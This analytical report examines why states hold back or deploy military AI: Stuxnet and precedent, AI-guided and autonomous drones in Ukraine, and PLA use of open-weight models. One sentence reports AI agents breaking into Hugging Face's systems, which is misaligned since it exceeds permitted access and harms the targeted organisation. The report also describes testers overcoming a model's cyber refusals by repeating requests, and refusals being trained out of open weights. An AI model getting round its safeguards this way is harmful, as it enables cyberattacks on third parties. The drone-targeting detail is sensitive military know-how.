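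In 2010 a programming error let the worm escape onto the internet, where security experts around the world analyzed it. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down, then decided to continue. In the following weeks, new versions disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. Officials estimated that the operation set Iran back by 18 months to two years, while some outside experts thought the delay was shorter.

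Obama repeatedly worried that if the United States admitted using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers would use the admission to justify their own attacks. He kept using cyberweapons but did not admit it publicly. The 2012 directive gave officials a public statement to use until they had a fuller communications strategy. It said that all American activities in cyberspace were consistent with the government's published principles.

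Secrecy therefore weakens fear of precedent as a constraint. A government that expects to hide an attack, or at least avoid admitting it, can hope to get the benefit without giving anyone an official example to cite. Obama had let a more destructive attack on Iran continue less than a year before officials raised precedent as an objection over Libya. He believed he had no good alternative, because Israel might otherwise bomb Iran and start a war.

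Iran responded despite the silence. In an April 2013 memo that The Intercept (2015) published, the NSA judged that Iranian attacks on American banks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had also destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012, four months after a similar attack on its own oil industry. The NSA concluded that Iran had shown a clear ability to learn from what others did. Iran did not need to believe that Stuxnet had made such attacks legitimate in order to copy a technique or retaliate for an attack.

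The exchange did not deter either side. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that American and Iranian officials both came to think they had to use cyberweapons. In 2018 President Trump cancelled the 2012 directive, which had required presidential approval for operations with significant consequences (Fifth Domain, *Trump has scrapped a 2012 policy on when to attack in cyberspace*, 2018). Later that year US Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian group that spread propaganda during the midterm elections, and Trump afterwards confirmed the operation. The old approval process had probably slowed such attacks, but the delays could have come from bureaucracy or fear of retaliation as much as from fear of precedent.

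### When the threat of an answer works

Reciprocity can keep two rivals from using a weapon even if each would gain by using it alone. Suppose they choose repeatedly whether to use it. In each period, a state gets R if both hold back, P if both use the weapon, and T if it alone uses it, where T > R > P. Each state holds back until it detects the other's use, and after that both use the weapon in every period.

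The weight on the future, δ, is today's value, between 0 and 1, of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. The chance that the other side detects a use is d.

A state that breaks the restraint once gains T − R immediately. If the rival detects this, the state loses R − P in every later period, and those losses are worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. The rival detects it only with probability d, so restraint holds if

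dδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

With R = 3 and P = 1, the condition gives these minimum values of δ:

| Chance of detection, d | Minimum δ if T = 5 | Minimum δ if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Restraint becomes harder to sustain as detection gets less likely or the advantage of acting alone grows. It also fails if leaders care little about the future, for example because they expect to lose a war this year.

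Stuxnet fits the condition fairly well. While the Iranians blamed their own engineers, the chance of detection (d) was low, so the United States had little reason to fear retaliation. After the worm escaped, d was much higher, but Obama still saw a large benefit in a few more weeks of sabotage, and Iran's ability to retaliate was limited.

The condition does not apply when the victim can never use the weapon itself. Al-Qaeda could not answer American drone strikes in kind, so the United States could expect one-sided use (T) to continue rather than give way to mutual use (P). Fear of precedent can still matter, because third countries can copy the attacker.

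Mistakes can also end restraint. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, restraint lasts 20 years on average, even if neither cheats. Rivals can reduce this danger by punishing a suspected violation for a limited time and then returning to restraint, but a milder punishment deters less.

Targeting software makes detection harder and mistakes worse. A missile leaves the same crater whether a language model or an analyst suggested the target, so the chance of detecting the model's use may be close to zero unless the user admits it. Two states that promised not to use frontier models for targeting would each have good reason to suspect the other and little way to check.

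### Precedent in the debate on military AI

Some officials have tried to set a good precedent for AI. The United States, for example, promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control and urged China and Russia to do the same. This follows Brennan's reasoning that a state has to meet the standards it wants from others, but leaders who already want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons give up little by making the promise. A stronger example would be a government giving up a useful AI system because it feared that others would copy its use.

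The US military confirmed during its 2026 campaign against Iran that it was using advanced AI tools. An administration that feared setting a precedent would probably have said less, as the Obama administration did about cyberattacks. The US government would presumably like other states to copy its promise that people make the final decision, but they can also cite the pace of the campaign as a precedent.

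## Wartime need and autonomous drones

Wartime need arises when a war raises the benefit of deploying a weapon, or the harm of going without it, until other constraints no longer prevent its deployment. The term describes what governments do under pressure, whether or not the law allows it. It differs from military necessity, a principle of international humanitarian law that permits the force a lawful military aim requires, but only if no other rule forbids it. Under that principle, an army close to defeat still may not target civilians.

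In the decision rule from the first section, war can raise B, the benefit of a working system, and can make holding back harmful to the state. The table below shows the lowest reliability at which a state would deploy, with C kept at 20 and S at 15. These numbers are again invented.

| Pressure | Used near civilians (F = 400) | Used where few civilians live (F = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| B = 100 | 87% | 57% |
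| B = 200 | 73% | 34% |
| B = 200, and holding back costs 30 | 68% | 22% |

Doubling the benefit of using the weapon lowers the required reliability near civilians from 87 to 73 per cent. Moving the weapon to a place with few civilians lowers it from 87 to 57 per cent, even if the benefit stays the same. An army that sends unreliable drones over a front line may therefore be responding to the small number of civilians there as much as to wartime need.

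### The report from Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts described an offensive near Tripoli a year earlier. Forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish military support, had driven back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's statement that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating forces. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel credited these weapons with "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" because they could attack without a data link to an operator.

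The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone autonomously. KPBS (2021) points out that a crew can also fly it manually, and the word "or" in the panel's report leaves open whether ordinary armed drones carried out the attacks. The panel also did not say explicitly that an autonomous weapon killed anybody. The drone specialist Zachary Kallenborn says that if one did, it would probably be the first known case.

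The episode is also a poor example of wartime need, because the side with the Kargu-2 was advancing. The war between Russia and Ukraine provides much better evidence, because both armies are under heavy pressure and there are many recovered drones to examine.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots steer by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the radio link with a strong signal on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone therefore loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target.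 Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam their own side's drones.

With terminal guidance, a small onboard computer steers the drone for the last part of its flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and flips a switch. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then tracks the target while another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. A drone that locks on from 500 metres is still well outside the jammer's range and needs no signal afterwards. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 but still struck the target its operator had already selected, probably a Russian tank.

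Autonomous guidance also helps when nobody is jamming the link between drone and pilot. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in that link, during which a truck travelling at 64 kilometres per hour moves 36 to 53 metres.

These drones, too, run small dedicated models, which Ukrainian companies train on small sets of images. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that the software is very different from the AI that powers Claude (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

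Jamming makes autonomy attractive to armies but does not force them to adopt it, because they have other ways around jamming. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable keeps its pilot in control, although the cable adds weight, shortens the flight and leaves less room for explosives. Some reconnaissance drones switch to another radio frequency when the enemy jams the first.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their main aim in using technology was to take soldiers out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. But people steered all of these machines remotely, so Ukraine had moved its soldiers out of danger without handing their decisions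 to software.

### How much the software decides

The drones differ in how much they leave to a person.

| Stage | What a person still does | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to a chosen target | Picks the target | The Fourth Law's module (Ukraine), Molniya (Russia) | Wide |
| Target recognition | Confirms or rejects what the software finds | Modules such as ZIR (Ukraine) | Limited, but growing |
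| Choice within a chosen place | Picks the place | Drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia (Russia) | Limited |
| Search of an area alone | Launches the drone | V2U (Russia), a drone used in Crimea (Ukraine) | Limited and hard to confirm |
| Large coordinated swarm | Sets the group's task | Experiments in both countries | Trial |

ZIR, the Ukrainian recognition module, is about the size of a bar of soap. Its makers trained it on public images to recognise infantry, tanks, artillery and civilian cars, among other things. They say it can lock on to a target from one kilometre away and guide a drone by itself for up to three kilometres. By 2026 recognition software seems to have become common on some missions. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says it appears in practically every video of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian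 units release.

Long-range drones can fly far without a pilot, but people choose their targets. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone can hit oil refineries more than 1,250 kilometres away. Such drones follow a route of over 1,000 points and navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. Analysts choose the refinery beforehand and write a plan of 15 to 20 pages, and in early 2025 an operator still usually steered the final approach. A cheap FPV drone, by contrast, is flown by a pilot for most of the flight and by software at the end.

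Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July 2026 that a Ukrainian drone with no radio link had chosen its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Salon. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Fully autonomous quadcopters also reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Those drones were apparently preprogrammed, so they may have flown to fixed points instead of choosing targets.

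### What the numbers are worth

Companies, pilots and governments with an interest in the outcome supplied most of the available figures.

| Figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 per cent of most cheap FPV missions succeed, and 30 to 50 per cent for the best pilots | Early 2025 | Ukrainian operators |
| About 70 to 80 per cent succeed with guidance | Early 2025 | CSIS, from interviews |
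| A guidance module costs $50 to $100 | Early 2025 | The Fourth Law |
| Software recognises targets from 1 kilometre on average in combat, and up to 2 in good conditions | Early 2025 | CSIS, from interviews |
| Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, in a year when it built nearly 2 million | 2024 | CSIS |
| Units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision | August 2026 | Ukraine's defence ministry |

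The hit rates do not come from a controlled trial. CSIS elsewhere puts the improvement at three to four times, but a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent would be an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. Units may also save their guided drones for large, easily visible targets, which would make the software seem more effective than it is. The guidance only brings a drone within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

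Ukraine could have found the module worth buying even if the makers had greatly exaggerated its performance. Assuming a drone and its explosive cost $500, each hit costs about $3,300 at a 15 per cent hit rate. Adding a $100 module and raising the hit rate to 75 per cent cuts that to $800. The module breaks even if it raises the hit rate from 15 to just 18 per cent.

Guidance also reduces the training soldiers need. They can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice. For an army short of people, the shorter training may be as valuable as the extra hits.

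The technology's spread since 2024 is harder to measure. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who studies both countries' drones, that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent. Ukraine's defence ministry now wants computer vision and AI on every frontline drone eventually, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове стават все по-автономни*, a Bulgarian summary of a Business Insider article. These are aims, and in September 2026 Salon still described drones with such functions as a small percentage of the millions that the two sides had used. That percentage covers the whole war, so it could hide a rapid recent increase.

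### Russia's drones

Russia has followed much the same path. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) draws on official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers to examine several Russian drones.

Volunteers first built the Molniya, a foam and plywood attack drone, in garages, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. It reportedly cost about $300 at first, although versions with better cameras and a satellite link cost around $5,000. Every mass-produced version can home in on a target by itself if it loses contact with its pilot. Once the operator has locked on to a moving object that stands out from its background, the software can follow it, but it cannot tell a tank from a bus.

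The Lancet, a more refined attack drone, costs around $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 400 Lancets and 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2s in September 2025. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. A Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature that takes control in the final approach. But when ZALA Aero, the Lancet's maker, advertised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists studied the video and concluded that a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end.

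Russia has added similar guidance to some of its long-range drones. Ukrainian military sources said in December 2024 that Russia had started fitting AI to the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms*. Some Gerans, the Russian-made version, now guide themselves in the last phase of flight after an operator has selected the target.

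The V2U is probably more autonomous than any of these. It carries up to three kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres and has an onboard Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained a mobile-phone modem, but those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of contacting an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

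The newer V2U's missing modem is good evidence that nobody steers it in flight, but the drone could still be flying to coordinates that its crew entered before launch rather than picking its own targets. Its recognition software and a reported incident in May 2025 both make independent choice more likely. In that incident, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. However, the drones that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. Much of the technical evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless.

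Bondar infers that V2Us recognise each other by markings on their wings and can fly in groups of six or seven. Another company, Kronshtadt, has advertised larger swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that Russia has used them. By August 2025, industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

### Why people still choose most targets

In March 2025 CSIS said that neither side had fully autonomous weapons, mainly because the technology was immature. Both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and fake guns, and fog, snow and darkness make targets harder to identify on camera. False alarms are a particular problem when a drone searches a wide area with few real targets. Having a pilot pick the target avoids most of this difficulty, because the software then only has to follow the object, not identify it.

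Cost constrains guidance less than recognition. A $100 module is cheap, but fitting ZIR to a new type of drone can take up to a month, and engineers have to keep retraining recognition models as the enemy changes its camouflage. The V2U also needs a more powerful computer than a basic guidance module does. Russia accepted that expense, so cost probably affects how many such drones states build more than whether they try them.

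A drone that searches for targets autonomously can also attack its own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed vehicles and have captured many from each other, so identifying a tank's model does not show which side is using it. One of the experts UNN interviewed warned that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. The danger is smaller far behind enemy lines, where the Crimea strikes and many long-range missions take place.

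Few commanders have publicly said that they distrust the software. Any distrust they have is hard to distinguish from a correct estimate of its error rate. A unit that has lost several drones to a bad update has a practical reason to insist on a pilot, regardless of its views on autonomous killing.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may attack, differ between Ukraine and Russia. Salon reports that Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon or to limit the kinds of target it can attack. Nobody can alter or deactivate a V2U that has no modem after launch, so the only one of these controls that still applies is the limit on its targets.

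The drone that Fedorov described seems to conflict with Ukraine's rule, because an operator without a radio link cannot verify anything in the final stages. Perhaps someone granted an exception, or the rule did not cover the mission. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes exceptions easier to grant. Fedorov did not say why Ukraine decided not to mass-produce the drone. The reason could be the rule, the price or disappointing results.

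### Have the constraints collapsed?

Azhnyuk argues for letting these constraints collapse. He told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in microseconds and Ukraine waits minutes, hours or days for a human, Ukraine loses, and then "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". He sells such drones, and a test that NPR watched weakens his argument. A pilot chose a car, locked on and let go of the controls, a human choice that takes only seconds. The hours and days he mentions probably occur higher up the chain of command, where a more autonomous drone would not shorten them. His argument about speed is stronger for air defence.

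Most of the growth since 2024 did not break any rule or widely held norm. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon counts a drone as an autonomous weapon if a person has picked its target. Guidance spread quickly because it was cheap and useful, and almost nobody objected. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that war makes armies abandon their limits.

The V2U and the Crimea drone are better evidence. In March 2025, Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported that Bondar did not think anyone had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine. Thirteen months later, she judged that Russia probably had. The software had improved since her first assessment, while the war, the law and the diplomatic position had changed much less. This suggests that poor technology had been the main constraint on autonomous target selection, and that moral and legal objections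 were too weak to prevent it once the technology improved, at least in Russia.

A person still chooses the target in most attacks that use these drones. This is weak evidence of how strongly either army believes in human control, because cheap software works better when a pilot picks the target. The two armies have rarely had to choose between human control and military advantage. When they did, on missions without a radio link, each apparently tried a weapon that selects targets without a human.

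People may also be choosing from options that software has already narrowed down. Ukraine's Delta system, which shows information about the enemy on a shared map, uses AI to select drone videos for analysts to review. In early 2025, people still did most of the work of identifying what the videos showed. As software takes over more of that work, a pilot may attack whatever the map marks as a tank, much as officers in Gaza and Iran approved targets that a program had proposed.

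Companies are responding to the shortage of pilots by letting one person supervise several drones. Frontline Robotics, for example, has automated much of the flight to and from the target area, Dnes.bg reports, and Ark Robotics is developing software to coordinate thousands of machines. Requiring a person to approve each target limits how many drones that person can supervise. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target, they can check three a minute. If ten drones found targets in the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each, and the army would have to hire more operators, let some drones wait or accept the software's choices.

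## Spread of the capability to more states

Almost any government can buy the kind of computer found in Russia's V2U drone, or collect public images like those used by Ukraine's recognition software. General-purpose models are becoming almost as easy to get. A state without its own AI company can now download a model only months behind the best American ones, though using it in a war is much harder.

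### Access, diffusion and adoption

A state has access to a model if it can run the model, whether under a contract or from a download. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more states and groups, by purchase, copying, release or independent development. Effective military adoption means the armed forces use the capability in operations and fight better because of it. Effective adoption requires adoption capacity, which spreads much more slowly than model files.

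The Maven targeting system shows how large the gap can be between obtaining a capable model and putting it to military use. The Pentagon connected Claude to Maven in late 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a few months later, scores 142 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores about 152. A government that downloaded Kimi K2.6 therefore probably had a better general model than the one Maven started with, but it did not get Maven's data feeds or trained users.

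### How the capability spreads

Open-weight release is the fastest way for the capability to spread to more states. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

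Falling prices help states that rent models as well as those that run their own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cost of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, a stronger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). It cost $6.12 per task, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

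Cheaper hardware also helps the capability spread to more states. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Militaries also buy ordinary commercial products. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, report that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked suppliers for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from the speech company iFlytek. As the drone trade shows, exporters can also deliver a finished weapon with its software already installed, which saves the buyer much of the engineering.

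States can copy some of a model's capabilities without its developer's consent. In distillation, engineers train one model on the answers of another, which gives it some of the other's skill without the full development cost. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. But the papers and patents are evidence only of research, and few research projects lead to systems in military use.

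### How far open models trail

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

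| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Leading American companies also sometimes withhold their best models, which then don't appear in the comparison.

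AISI's range of four to seven months was down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the result does not show how well an open model would rank targets or advise a commander. It also does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later tests suggest they had not by the summer. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

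When progress is fast, a lead of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader could complete tasks only 36 to 55 per cent as long. A four-month lead is also longer than many military campaigns, including the 38 days of strikes on Iran.

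### China's armed forces and open models

Chinese military researchers first built on an American open model, Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted it into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce this on downloaded copies. Days after the report, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

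DeepSeek's models became popular in China in early 2025, and PLA units soon began asking for them by name. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. These are a tiny share of the PLA's purchasing, since its procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the study, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

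| Date | What PLA units asked for |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network |
| March 2025 | A cyber range that works with DeepSeek and supports "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for radar and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Qwen |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that supports work with Qwen and DeepSeek |

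McFaul and Bresnick describe the three requests from 2025, and the other two come from a US congressional report summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). McFaul and Bresnick also found undated requests to use DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and in propaganda tools for "psychological attack". The congressional report also describes a request for comments, issued in May, on running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a military network with no internet connection. A closed model on a foreign company's servers could not work on that network.

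The "DeepSeek-70B" in the request for Nvidia chips is probably a model that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. If so, a PLA laboratory wanted to run a Chinese version of an American model on American chips that the US government had banned from export to China.

These notices show what units wanted to buy. Some may not have led to purchases, and the congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. In *Artificial Eyes*, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future judges that the PLA is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but it relies on the claims of a contractor that says it supplied the model and has good commercial reasons to say so. By the standard used here, there is strong evidence of Chinese military access to frontier-level open models and of purchases, but only weak evidence of deployment.

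Some Chinese military experts doubt that the models are ready. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a PLA artillery and air defence academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous machines. They said the V3 model sometimes produced unstable or high-risk outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complained that delays varied between queries and that tests were too small to prove much. If those doubts have kept DeepSeek out of weapons, reliability is constraining the PLA much as it has constrained Western forces.

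Open models are also easier to manipulate than secret ones, because an enemy can download the same file and search at leisure for inputs that mislead it. Some of the analysts whom Cheung and Lau cite worry about such manipulation. A military unit could reduce the risk by retraining its copy on secret data.

### Does diffusion level power or leave it concentrated?

On one view, the spread of military AI erodes the lead of rich states because militarily useful systems do not need much computing power. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that US policy has wrongly treated the computing used to train a model as a measure of its danger. Ukraine's forces use models roughly 1,000 times smaller than the smallest language models, running on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers with about a fourteenth of the power of a top data-centre chip. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun could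 train an equally narrow detector to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Export controls on advanced chips would not stop either project. Gupta and Reddie add that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models on chips that complied with the controls.

The opposing view is that computing, data and organisation keep power concentrated. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, considers the gap in computing power still significant, mainly because of US export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Even DeepSeek says it does not have enough high-end computing to serve many customers with its strongest model. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a new data centre, but Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them, according to a Bloomberg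 report relayed by UDN's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力*.

McFaul and Bresnick conclude from the PLA's requests that restricting chips would slow its adoption of AI. Some units do prefer American chips. In July 2024, one required its supplier to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 processors. But a headquarters needs far less computing to run a finished model than a company needs to train one, and sixteen H100s make up a small cluster. Chip controls therefore probably slow the development of new Chinese models more than they limit the military use of existing ones. But they would greatly constrain a military that wanted to run thousands of cyber agents at once.

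Organisation may be the more lasting advantage. CSET reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many defence experts worried that the PLA was behind the US military in fielding AI. Those articles predate DeepSeek's success, so they are weak evidence about China's current models. But a good model would not by itself fix slow procurement or poor training. American allies, who have had easy access to US models, face similar obstacles. A September 2026 study listed in CSET's *Reports* found that the main barriers to AI decision support for coalitions were political or bureaucratic. In another study listed there, Andrew Lohn warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee any military benefit.

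How easily the capability spreads depends on the system. Small recognition models are already widespread, and a poor state can fit them to cheap drones. A campaign like the one in Iran also needs satellites, secure networks, long-range weapons and staff who have practised together, and few states have all of these. Cyber operations fall in between. A strong open model can replace some scarce experts, but a state still has to get into the right network and control the effects.

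### What diffusion does to each constraint

Deployment becomes cheaper as the capability spreads to more states. In the invented example from the first section, a system with 85 per cent reliability was worth −10. The table varies the system's cost C, its reliability q, and the legal, political and retaliatory harm S.

| Case | q | C | S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before diffusion | 0.85 | 20 | 15 | −10 |
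| Cost falls | 0.85 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| Cost falls, but rivals can now retaliate | 0.85 | 5 | 25 | −5 |
| Only the model becomes free | 0.85 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| Cost falls, but the open model is less reliable | 0.82 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

The second row applies only if the whole system becomes cheaper, including servers, sensor connections and staff training. If the model accounted for only a quarter of the original cost, getting it free would not be enough to change the decision. A cheap model also helps little if it fails more often, because a drop of three percentage points in reliability cancels the entire saving.

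When models are open, suppliers lose much of their power to refuse. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few cyber tasks but complied after testers repeated the request a few times. Anyone who holds the weights can often train the refusals away. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk do not cover open ones.

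If every American company refused to serve a foreign army, that army could use open models instead, which would leave it several months behind the frontier. The Pentagon would have more trouble doing the same because the strongest open models are Chinese, and the chairmen behind the congressional report want to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work. American suppliers may therefore keep more influence over their own government than over foreign ones.

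Open weights also give small states some of the independence from foreign suppliers that France sought through Mistral, without the expense of supporting a national company. These states still have to buy the chips.

A state has the same legal duties whether it bought the software or downloaded it for free. But few states are known to review new weapons regularly, so wider access probably means more use without a proper legal review. It could also weaken the norm that people choose targets, by making brief human checks routine in more armies.

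A state no longer has reason to forgo a capability for fear of setting a precedent once other states have it and intend to use it anyway. PLA units were requesting DeepSeek for comparing images and analysing flight paths in August 2025, months before the United States used Claude in its war with Iran. American restraint in Iran would probably not have changed what they wanted. A government can still set a precedent by how it uses a widely held system, for example by letting it attack people without human approval.

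The spread of frontier AI to more states clearly strengthens only one constraint, the threat of retaliation. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but had not yet delivered to users. A state with a modest budget could use such attacks to retaliate against a stronger enemy that relies heavily on computers.

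The threat of retaliation deters attackers only if the victim can identify them, and attackers who run an open model on their own machines have no company account that could be inspected. Investigators also have more suspects as more states acquire the same tools. The spread of these tools could therefore give more states the means to retaliate while also making secret attacks safer for the attacker. Defenders benefit too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026.

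No state is publicly known to have held back a military AI system because its rivals had acquired one too. The rise in S from 15 to 25 in the table is a plausible effect of diffusion, but it has not been observed. Even if it occurred, it might not change what a state at war does. If holding back were worth −30, as in the earlier wartime example, the state would deploy in all five cases.

### Armed groups

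The cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance code would have faced few safeguards if it had run an open-weight model on its own computer, but it would still have had to build a working rocket.

Most armed groups have little of the intelligence data, secure computing or specialist staff that targeting software needs. Cyberattacks and small drones suit them better. There is very little public evidence that any group has used a frontier model successfully in an attack. A state sponsor that supplies finished drones may help a group more than a downloaded model would.

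A government may reasonably doubt the value of giving up a military AI capability that its non-state enemies can keep, because some constraints barely apply to armed groups. International humanitarian law binds these groups in civil wars, but they cannot join a treaty between states, and a group with no cities or power stations has less to lose from retaliation.

### Agreements with many parties

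As the capability spreads, an agreement on military AI would also need to include more states. If each party independently complies with probability 0.98, the chance that all n parties comply is 0.98^n, which falls as n grows.

| Parties | Chance that all comply | Compliance needed from each for a 90% chance overall | Pairs of states that may suspect each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 97.9% | 10 |
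| 50 | 36% | 99.8% | 1,225 |
| 128 | 8% | 99.9% | 8,128 |

The last row uses the number of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). With 50 parties, the expected number of violators is one, even though each state is very likely to comply.

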